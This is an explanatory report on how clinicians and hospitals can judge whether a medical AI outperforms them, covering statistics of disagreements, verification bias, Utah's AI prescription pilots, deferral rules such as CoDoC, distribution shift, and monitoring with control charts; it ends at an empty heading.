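Most of a long record doesn't help the radiologist judge whether the AI is better than she is, because patients about whom both are right or both are wrong don't favor either one. In the invented example with 1,000 patients, this was true of 770. Among the other 230, the AI was right about 190 and the clinician about 40. That difference of 150 patients accounts for the AI's entire lead of 95% to 80%.

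So what she needs is a count of disagreements in which somebody later found out who was right. If the two were equally good, each would win about half. Suppose the AI really wins two in three. To have an 80% chance of showing this, with the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, takes about 70 settled disagreements:

n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) / (⅔ − ½)]² ≈ 68

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The number needed depends heavily on how often the AI wins. Fewer than 20 would be enough if it won five in six, as in the invented example, but nearly 800 would be needed if it won 55%.

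For cancers, the radiologist would again have to wait a long time. Suppose the AI finds 80.5% of them and she finds 73.8%, with independent errors. They would disagree about nine cancers a year, the AI would be right in 59% of those cases, and it would take roughly 25 years to show that it was better. If they mostly missed the same cancers, they would disagree less often, but the AI would be right in a larger share of the disagreements. If they disagreed on 15% of cancers, ten years would be enough.

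The clinician should count cancers and false alarms separately. Most women screened are healthy, so most of her disagreements with the AI are about healthy women, and whichever of the two flags cancer more readily will be wrong in most of those. A single tally would also give a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer.

For this morning's mammogram, the clinician needs to know specifically how often the AI is right when it flags a woman and the clinician has found nothing. Suppose that of the 95 women it flags in a year, she would dismiss 35, and 6 of those 35 have cancer. The AI is then right in about 17% of these disagreements, but after only one year the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 33%. After five years at the same rate, the range would be about 12% to 23%.

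Even the bottom of the first range is about 16 times the risk of an average woman at screening. If the clinician would recall anyone with a 5% chance of cancer, one year of these cases would be enough for her to decide what to do, although decades of them might not show who was the better reader. She needs fewer cases the further the chance of cancer is from the threshold at which she would change her decision. But somebody would have to find out whether each of the 35 women had cancer, and ordinarily nobody does.

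### What spoils the count

When the radiologist dismisses a flag, the woman goes home without a biopsy. This leads to verification bias, which distorts a record when the decision to check an answer depends on one of the parties being compared. Here is an invented year of 25 cancers, continuing the same example:

| | AI flagged it | AI cleared it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist would recall | 14 | 4 |
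| Radiologist would clear | 6 | 1 |

The AI found 20 cancers and the radiologist found 18. But if only the women she recalls have a biopsy, the service learns of just her 18. She appears to have found all of them and the AI only 14 of them. The AI can't score higher than she does in this comparison, because it leaves out every cancer she misses.

Follow-up helps, but slowly. If three of the six cancers that only the AI found cause symptoms within two years, the record will still put her ahead, with 18 of 21 cancers found to the AI's 17. A screening service could correct this by recalling a random sample of the women the AI had flagged but radiologists had cleared, then scaling up the results. To find cancers that both had missed, it would need to test some of the women both had cleared, which would be harder to justify because nearly all of them would be healthy.

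If the reference standard is the opinion of the people the AI competes with, or of the people who sell it, testing more cases gives a more precise estimate of how often the AI agrees with them rather than how often it is right.

A large total can also include very few cases from a particular group. If one cancer in ten occurs in women with some uncommon feature, five perfect years include only about 12 such cancers. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 22% for the miss rate. A radiologist whose patient has that feature therefore knows very little about how well the AI performs for such women, however good its overall record is.

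The way hospitals choose products can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose 20 companies sell systems that all find 80% of cancers, and a hospital tests each system on 125 cancers. By luck alone, the best result will probably be about 87%. The hospital will buy that system expecting 87% and get about 80%. It can avoid this mistake by testing the winner again on new cases and ignoring the first result. Early luck may also have improved the record of the radiologist's AI. Hospitals tend to stop using systems that do badly early on, so some of the systems still in use years later will have been lucky at the start.

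### The first 250 prescriptions in Utah

Utah has tried to write a number like this into a contract. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has been handling requests to renew prescriptions that clinicians wrote. Reports differ on how many cases doctors must check first. The October 2025 contract requires physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients, counted across all drugs, before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review renewals after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and then they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

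According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has changed the agreement so that each group of medications moves to the next phase only after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must also approve the move. This is close to what Fortune (2026) reported in January, before the change, that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, but the report didn't match the contract at the time.

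The change matters because the original list had about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would have come to little more than one per drug. With 250 cases without an error in each group, the upper limit on each group's error rate is 1.2%. A group may still contain drugs with very different risks. The contract's list puts amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, in the same cardiovascular class as flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that the office later removed from the programme. In a group of 20 equally common drugs, each would have about 12 cases, so the upper limit on the error rate for any one drug would again be 22%.

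The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the contract counted patients. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that many people come straight back to renew a second or third drug (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). If the system overlooks a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong, so one patient's renewals are not independent cases. If 250 clean prescriptions came from 125 patients, they would be closer to 125 tests than 250, and the upper limit would be nearer 2.4%.

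"Clean" here means that a physician working with Doctronic agreed with the AI. Agreement is quick to measure, but it doesn't show what happened to the patients. The outcomes of this first phase also don't show how the AI would do by itself, because a doctor checks every renewal before it goes out.

The early results were imperfect even by this standard. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered this overcautious about 30% of the time.

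The state's data also include a higher figure. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed the cases the first had not approved, and that at least one of the two was satisfied in 97% of all recommended renewals. Because the second physician saw only the disputed cases, this review could only raise the agreement rate. A fair check would also have included some of the approved renewals. The office has since begun an independent review.

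Fortune also reported Doctronic's statement that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The company's proposal, which is part of the contract, shows that this figure is the share of 500 urgent-care video consultations in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's. Planning treatment in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a drug. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same consultations. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of cases, but the proposal doesn't give the share in which they preferred the clinician's.

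The Doctronic contract lists what the company must measure but sets no pass mark, while Utah's later contracts do. Legion Health's system, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A system with four disagreements in the first 250, the most allowed, could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. With the nine allowed in the next 1,000, the rate could be about 1.6%. These are useful limits on how often doctors object, although a trivial objection counts the same as a dangerous mistake.

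The state's rules for pilots in which AI starts new treatments come closer to making that distinction. They require at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should prevent the AI from prescribing. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the first of these pilots, in which physicians review the prescriptions for 100 acne patients before they are sent and those for another 400 afterwards. But the AI can miss a hard stop only in a patient who has one. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the AI catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in four.

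Three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Here too, what a count of zero shows depends on how many patients there were and whether anyone would have noticed and reported a problem. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office acknowledged that it couldn't yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because nobody knows how the people who choose to use the system differ from other patients.

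## How much better must the AI be, and for which patients?

An AI system can make fewer mistakes than a clinician and still be the worse choice, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 50 of them are ill. The AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, while the clinician manages 94% on both. On average, their errors look like this:

| | Ill patients missed | False alarms | All errors | Accuracy |
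|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 96.2% |
| Clinician | 3 | 57 | 60 | 94.0% |

A hospital that chose by accuracy would choose the AI. The AI would raise 28.5 fewer false alarms than the clinician but miss seven more patients who are ill, or about four fewer false alarms for each extra miss. So if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, the clinician is the better choice, despite being less accurate.

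How much better the AI would have to be depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as bad, an AI with the same specificity would need a sensitivity of about 88% to match the clinician. If a miss is 19 times as bad, it would need 91%. The maker might reach that sensitivity just by lowering the cutoff at which the AI calls a patient ill, but this would also cause more false alarms.

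The answer also depends on how many of the patients are ill. Here are the same AI and the same clinician in three clinics:

| Share of patients who are ill | The clinician is the better choice if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 43 false alarms |
| 5% | 4 false alarms |
| 30% | half a false alarm |

The AI might therefore be the right choice for screening and the wrong one for a specialist clinic, even if its sensitivity and specificity were the same in both. In practice they would probably differ, since referred patients often have more advanced disease.

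### From costs to a threshold

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it. She should treat if the probability is higher than

harm of treating a healthy patient / (harm of treating a healthy patient + benefit of treating an ill one)

If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/(1 + k), which is 20% when k is 4 and 5% when k is 19. In 1980 they added the option of a further test, which gives two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and orders the test in between.

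In the invented figures for the radiologist, about 17% of the women the AI flags but she would dismiss have cancer. She should recall these women if her threshold is 5%, but not if it is 20%. Even if she knew the AI's accuracy exactly, she could not work out from it which threshold to use.

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence scientists need to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A scientist should want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a deadly ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Heather Douglas later argued that scientists also make such judgements earlier, for instance when they classify a borderline tissue sample.

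The maker of a mammography system makes a judgement of this kind when it sets the cutoff for "recall". A radiologist who defers to a "recall" result therefore accepts the maker's estimate of how likely cancer is, and also its view of how bad a missed cancer is, which she may not know.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave decisions to others. This is a good approach for medical AI. If the system reports a 17% chance of cancer, the radiologist can apply her own threshold. Rudner had anticipated the reply and pointed out that somebody still has to accept the probability itself. That is true, but a screening service can check whether such figures are well calibrated, but not whether a maker weighed the harms correctly.

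### Using both opinions

So far the hospital has had to choose between the AI and the clinician, but it has other options if both examine every patient. The next table shows the total harm across 1,000 patients, assuming that the AI's errors are independent of the clinician's. One false alarm counts as one unit of harm.

| Rule | Miss = 1 false alarm | Miss = 4 | Miss = 10 | Miss = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
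| Follow the AI | 39 | 69 | 129 | 229 |
| Follow the clinician | 60 | 69 | 87 | 117 |
| Treat only if both say "ill" | 14 | 51 | 126 | 250 |
| Treat if either says "ill" | 84 | 86 | 90 | 96 |

Always following the AI is not the best rule here, however the hospital weighs the harms. Patients whom only the clinician judges ill have a 15% chance of being ill, while those whom only the AI flags have an 8% chance. Following the AI would mean treating the patients with the 8% chance and not those with the 15% chance, which can't make sense.

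This result depends on the invented numbers, and it would change if the AI and the clinician made errors on the same patients. It also requires the clinician to do a full reading for every patient. A hospital that wants to save some of her time needs a rule for deciding which patients she should see.

### Letting the machine abstain

The oldest such rule comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and passing the case to a person counts as a loss of d, the machine should answer only when its best answer has a probability of at least 1 − d of being correct. For example, if passing a case on is a tenth as bad as an error, that probability must be at least 90%.

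The rule can also handle unequal harms. Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a referral to a clinician is 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The machine should clear patients whose chance of illness is below 10%, flag those above 60%, and refer everyone in between. These cutoffs resemble Pauker and Kassirer's pair of thresholds, with the clinician in place of the further test.

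Chow's rule gives every referral the same weight, however good the clinician is at that kind of case. If the machine is 70% sure and she would be right only 60% of the time, referring the patient makes a mistake more likely. Methods called "learning to defer", a name David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in 2018, are meant to fix this. Here the machine defers to the clinician, the reverse of the deference discussed so far.

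Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. A classifier makes diagnoses, and a "rejector" decides which cases to hand over. They want to minimise the errors of the whole team:

errors = cases the machine keeps and gets wrong + cases it hands over and the expert gets wrong

The best policy is to hand a case to the expert when she is more likely than the model to be right about it. Training can't easily minimise a raw count of errors, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore minimise a smooth substitute and prove that it is "consistent", meaning that with enough data, minimising it also minimises the errors. The method needs only examples of the expert's past decisions, so nobody has to describe what she is good at.

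### CoDoC

A hospital usually can't retrain the AI it has bought. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a system called CoDoC that works with a locked product. It sees only the product's confidence score, so it suits an opaque system well. Setting it up takes four steps:

1. The hospital collects past cases with three facts about each: the AI's score, the clinician's answer and the truth, for example from a biopsy.
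2. It chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 for how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity.
3. For each possible score, CoDoC estimates whether the clinician would do better than the AI.
4. It hands over new patients whose scores fall in the range where she would, and uses the AI's answer for the rest.

For the scores at which the AI would clear a patient, the calculation in the third step comes down to this:

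advantage of handing over = λ × (share of all ill patients who have this score and whom the clinician flags) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom she flags)

The first part is the benefit the clinician would add by catching ill patients the AI misses, and the second is the harm her false alarms would do. When the AI's score is high enough to flag a patient, the benefit comes instead from healthy patients she would clear, and the harm from ill patients she would clear by mistake.

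Any one score may have very few past cases, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. An earlier method searched for the cutoffs that had worked best. The two methods gave nearly identical results with plenty of data, but CoDoC did better on new patients when data were scarce.

The choice of λ is a judgement about harm, and it is easy to get wrong. Setting λ to ½ gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but it means counting a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm if 5% of patients are ill, and 199 times as bad if 0.5% are ill.

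Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In this version, the cases that CoDoC referred to clinicians went to the usual two readers with arbitration.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
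| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The AI was less accurate than the two readers, but adding it in the right places gave better results than the two readers alone. In the last version, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The abstract reports 25% fewer false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

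CoDoC referred more of the women over 70 to the reader, although it was not given the women's ages. In this age group, the AI raised far more false alarms than the reader. CoDoC recovered much of the accuracy the AI had lost in the group, but it was not more accurate than the reader.

A second test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems, but not the two best, which were already much better than the radiologists. To find out whether a better rule might have worked, the researchers trained CoDoC on the same cases they used to score it. Even then it barely beat those two systems, so no rule based on their confidence scores could have helped much.

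That is the best case so far for simply deferring to the AI, but it covers only rules that use the AI's score. A radiologist might still have recognised some of the AI's errors from the X-ray or from talking to the patient.

These were simulations using old readings, run by a team made up mostly of Google employees. The radiologists had read every mammogram, and they might read differently if they knew that a machine had already removed the easy ones. For the woman whose mammogram began this report, CoDoC would choose whether the AI or the radiologist decides. If her score fell in the AI's range, the radiologist would never see the image, so there would be no disagreement to resolve. But the AI can give a confident but wrong score for an image unlike any it has learned from.

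### Newer versions of the idea

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies the approach to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the patients between them reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

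A clinician's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) models a radiologist who tires over the working week, using 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. The new method sends her more cases when she is accurate and fewer as she tires, leaving the rest to the AI, while the standard method sends her nearly the same share throughout. The new method is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but a hospital would need to know how tired its radiologists are and how much fatigue reduces their accuracy.

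*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets language models answer, hand the case over, or first ask for more information. Some differences between models showed up only when the researchers counted asking separately from handing over. But the cases were synthetic, and there was no clinically validated standard for when handing over is right, so the researchers could not score it as a correct decision. Anyone who wants to use a rule for handing over cases in a clinic will have the same problem.

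### An AI that held back in one visit in five

At least one clinic already uses an AI that abstains. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied a virtual urgent-care service in Los Angeles run with the company K Health. Before a video visit, patients answer about 25 questions in a chat, and the AI gives the physician suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals.

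The AI withholds these suggestions when the patient's chance of needing an emergency department is neither low nor high. It then shows only advice to consider sending the patient there. This is like Chow's middle range, although it depends on the urgency of the case rather than the AI's confidence in its diagnosis. In the summer of 2024, the AI withheld its suggestions in 133 of 639 visits with complete records (21%).

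The researchers compared the AI with physicians in 461 of the remaining visits. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of them and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% for the physicians. The AI's lead varied a great deal with the complaint:

| Complaint | AI rated better | Physician rated better |
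|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Respiratory | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Vaginal | 14.4% | 14.4% |

Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, objects that the AI did not have to handle a fifth of even these simple cases, while the physicians had to see those patients too. The objection is fair against headlines about AI beating doctors, but leaving out those visits probably doesn't explain the AI's whole lead. If the 133 visits had counted, the AI would have had to trail the physicians by about 35 percentage points on them to lose its overall advantage in optimal ratings.

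His other objections are more serious. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and employees of K Health, which paid for the study, took part in the review. In more than half of the visits where the AI and the physician differed, the first two reviewers disagreed enough that a third had to join them. Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They also don't know whether the physicians looked at the AI's suggestions, which were visible only to those who scrolled down, or what happened to the patients afterward.

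No one reviewed the 133 visits to see whether the AI had withheld recommendations for the right patients. Physicians were better than the AI at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department, which suggests that it was reasonable to let them judge urgency. But this evidence is weak because it comes from the visits in which the AI did make recommendations.

### Targets that people have set

IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised. It photographs the eyes of people with diabetes and looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and no doctor checks its answers. The company had to commit in advance to targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, which it had discussed with the FDA.

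Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Measured against a specialist centre's grading of better photographs, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The system passed, but the statistical test required only that the true sensitivity be above 75% and the true specificity above 77.5%. The margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, which rules out 75%, but the true figure could be below 85%.

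The targets make more sense given what would otherwise happen to these patients. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, and they cite studies in which ophthalmologists found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, who can correct it before anyone starts treatment. A device that misses one case in eight is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise have no examination, but it may not be an improvement for a patient who already sees a good specialist every year.

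The device missed 25 of the 198 people with disease, but judging by the photographs, only one of those 25 had a form that threatened their sight. It also gave no result for 33 people because their images were too poor to read, and 10 of them had the disease. A clinic that treated no result as a negative result would have missed those 10 as well.

A more general attempt at a threshold comes from Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*. It simulates how accurate an AI must be to keep nurses' errors below a target, using the formula

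error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

In the model, the nurse's reliance (how often she follows the AI) rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with her experience. When the AI is 89.4% accurate, a novice with a complex task follows it about 94% of the time. Multiplying that by the AI's 10.6% error rate gives about 10%, so she needs an AI that is at least 89.4% accurate to keep her errors below 10%. A nurse with ten years' experience and a simple task needs one that is only 80.6% accurate.

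These figures rest on little evidence. The link between accuracy and reliance comes from nine data points about online workers who used an AI to predict the outcomes of speed dates. Tajima chose the effects of experience and difficulty on theoretical grounds, and calls the thresholds illustrative. In the main model, Tajima also assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right. Without that assumption, the novice's threshold rises slightly, to 91.7% if she is right 60% of the time on her own. If the experienced nurse is right no more than 70% of the time on her own, even a perfect AI can't bring errors below 10%, because she follows it too rarely.

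It makes sense for the threshold to depend on the user and the task, but the model still measures the AI by accuracy alone. Its strictest requirement is 94.9% accuracy, for a novice doing a complex task with a target error rate below 5%. A program that called all 1,000 patients in the first example healthy would meet that requirement.

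## When does a good record stop predicting the next case?

A clinician who uses an AI's record on past patients to judge its answer about the next one has to assume that this patient resembles the earlier ones in every way that affects the AI's answers. When the system is opaque, nobody can list those ways.

Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the patients, equipment or practice behind a record and those the system now meets. Sometimes only the mix of patients changes. Suppose an AI finds 90% of cancers in fatty breasts and 60% in dense ones. Its overall sensitivity is then an average:

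sensitivity = (share of cancers in fatty breasts × 90%) + (share in dense breasts × 60%)

If software finds 90% of cancers in fatty breasts and 60% in dense breasts, and two thirds of the cancers in its record were in fatty breasts, it will have found 80% of them overall. In a clinic where two thirds of the cancers are in dense breasts, the same software will find 70%. A hospital that knew the separate rates for fatty and dense breasts could calculate the drop in advance.

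A change in what a sign means is harder to cope with. In the pneumonia records Caruana described in 2015, asthma was a sign of low risk only as long as asthmatic patients went to intensive care. Few of those patients had gone without that care, so the records could hardly have shown what would happen without it.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

An older study shows how a neural network can score well for the wrong reason. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested it on new X-rays from both sources and from a group of hospitals in Indiana, using 158,323 X-rays in all. They measured its performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

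| Where the test X-rays came from | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861 on the combined set. A network could easily learn such a rule, because the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. This is shortcut learning, in which a system picks up a feature that goes with the right answer in its training data but isn't a sign of the disease.

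The network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, so its lower score in Indiana doesn't show that it got worse there. The pooled score of 0.931 was misleading because it also reflected comparisons between patients at different hospitals. A doctor at Mount Sinai never has to make those comparisons, so the pooled score was a poor guide for her even before the network was tested in Indiana.

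The researchers tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original two hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one, the network's score improved on X-rays from the original two but not on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures for Indiana are imprecise. Networks trained on X-rays from just one hospital also did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, so a network doesn't always perform worse at a new hospital.

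A system's performance can also drop within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a network for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran until January 2022. The two sets overlapped in time, so the later date may not fully explain the drop.

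### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises a 2021 outside test in which the model had an AUC of 0.63 and identified 33% of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests gave AUCs between 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.83.

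One possible cause was that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could warn a doctor about an infection she already suspected. Such warnings would improve the model's record without giving her new information.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted just the predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for infection, the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80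 and 0.90, so the new version seems to do more than repeat what doctors already suspect.

Even so, the same score from this model means different things in different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis patients, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at 14 points out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A patient with 30 points would set off the alarm in Michigan but not at Emory. A doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what a given score means.

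Some patients are also missing from the record. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out people who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The good results don't apply to these patients, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues also report Epic's statement that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after it did badly in a test.

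### Averages that hide a group

A good average record can hide poor performance on the patients who matter most. In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification. One of their examples was detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung in X-ray collections already have a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and a network can learn to look for the tube.

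Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung, and 80 of them already have a drain. The AI finds the collapsed lung in 76 of those 80, but in only 10 of the 20 without a drain. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, but it is 50% for the untreated patients, who are the only ones for whom the finding would be new information.

A hospital can break the record down by age, sex or race because it has this information on file. Before it can do so by chest drains, somebody has to suspect that drains matter and go through the X-rays to note which ones show them.

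### A different last option

Large language models have impressive records on medical examinations. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions.

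All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, OpenAI's o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3's from 80.9% to 42.6%. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the models were matching familiar patterns more than reasoning about the patient.

That may be true, but the altered question is also harder. Choosing "none" requires confidence that every other option is wrong, not just recognition of the right answer. The researchers didn't give the questions to doctors, who might also have done worse on the altered versions. Scores fell least for the two models designed to reason at length, and newer models have since replaced all six, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems.

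Whatever the cause, a hospital that knew only Llama's 80.9% could not have guessed that a change of wording would halve it. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a summary of a Stanford-Harvard report, describes similar declines in 2025 when models had to ask questions or cope with incomplete information. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a 2026 simulation, an ordinary back-and-forth with a patient changed the accuracy of six models by no more than about six percentage points, but their accuracy dropped markedly when the simulated patient's thinking was biased. Examination questions don't include the firm and mistaken ideas that real patients often have about what is wrong with them.

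### Does the record survive an update?

The radiologist's AI may have had several versions over its years of use. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) compares an early and a later prototype of Siemens software for detecting brain haemorrhages, both run on the same 996 scans from a German hospital.

| | Haemorrhages found | Haemorrhages missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
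|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 80 | 23 | 22 | 95.5% |
| Later version | 91 | 12 | 44 | 94.4% |

The later version missed about half as many haemorrhages but raised twice as many false alarms, and its accuracy was slightly lower. It is almost certainly the better version, since finding one more haemorrhage is worth two extra false alarms. But a doctor who had learned from experience with the early version how often a flag was right would now overestimate it, because the share of flagged patients who had a haemorrhage fell from 78% to 67%.

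*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper from the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, notes that the FDA has historically approved locked systems, which don't keep learning in use. Their makers still issue updates. The FDA lets a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes planned changes and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a maker specified in advance. These rules govern whether a maker may release a new version, but a clinic can't use them to work out how much of the old record still applies.

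A clinic can check a new version by running it on old cases, as Tombach and colleagues did. Suppose a screening service has five years of stored mammograms, and follow-up has shown for most of them who had cancer. The service could learn within days how the new version would have done, which isn't possible with a new drug. The test is fair only if the maker did not train the new version on those mammograms. It also can't show how well the software will work with a scanner that the clinic bought last month.

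### Watching the results

Hospitals can look for some of these failures without knowing how a system works. The oldest method is the control chart, which comes from factories. Staff plot a result month by month and investigate if it falls outside limits around its expected value. If an AI has a sensitivity of s and n cancers occur each month, the usual limits on the number it finds are

n × s ± 3 × √(n × s × (1 − s))

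In a national service with 250 cancers a month, an AI with 80% sensitivity would find about 200, and the chart's lower limit would be about 181. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the monthly count would fall below that limit and trigger an alarm in about four months out of five. The radiologist has only 25 cancers a year, so she would expect the AI to find 20, with a lower limit of 14. After the same fall in sensitivity, her yearly count would drop below 14 less than once in 20 years.

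Even the national chart would be late, because a missed cancer can go undiscovered for two years. The service could also count flags, which it knows immediately. At the rates in the radiologist's example, an AI that reads 600,000 mammograms a year flags about 220 women a week. If a new scanner doubled its false alarms, the count would jump to about 390, and somebody would notice in the first week. But most flagged women don't have cancer, so if the AI began to miss half the cancers it now finds, the count would fall only to about 196, which is within the normal range.

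Errors in a small group of patients are also hard to see on a chart. If, say, one in 50 cancers occurred in women with breast implants and the AI started to miss all of those cancers, the national count of cancers found would fall by about four a month.

### Five models watching a sixth

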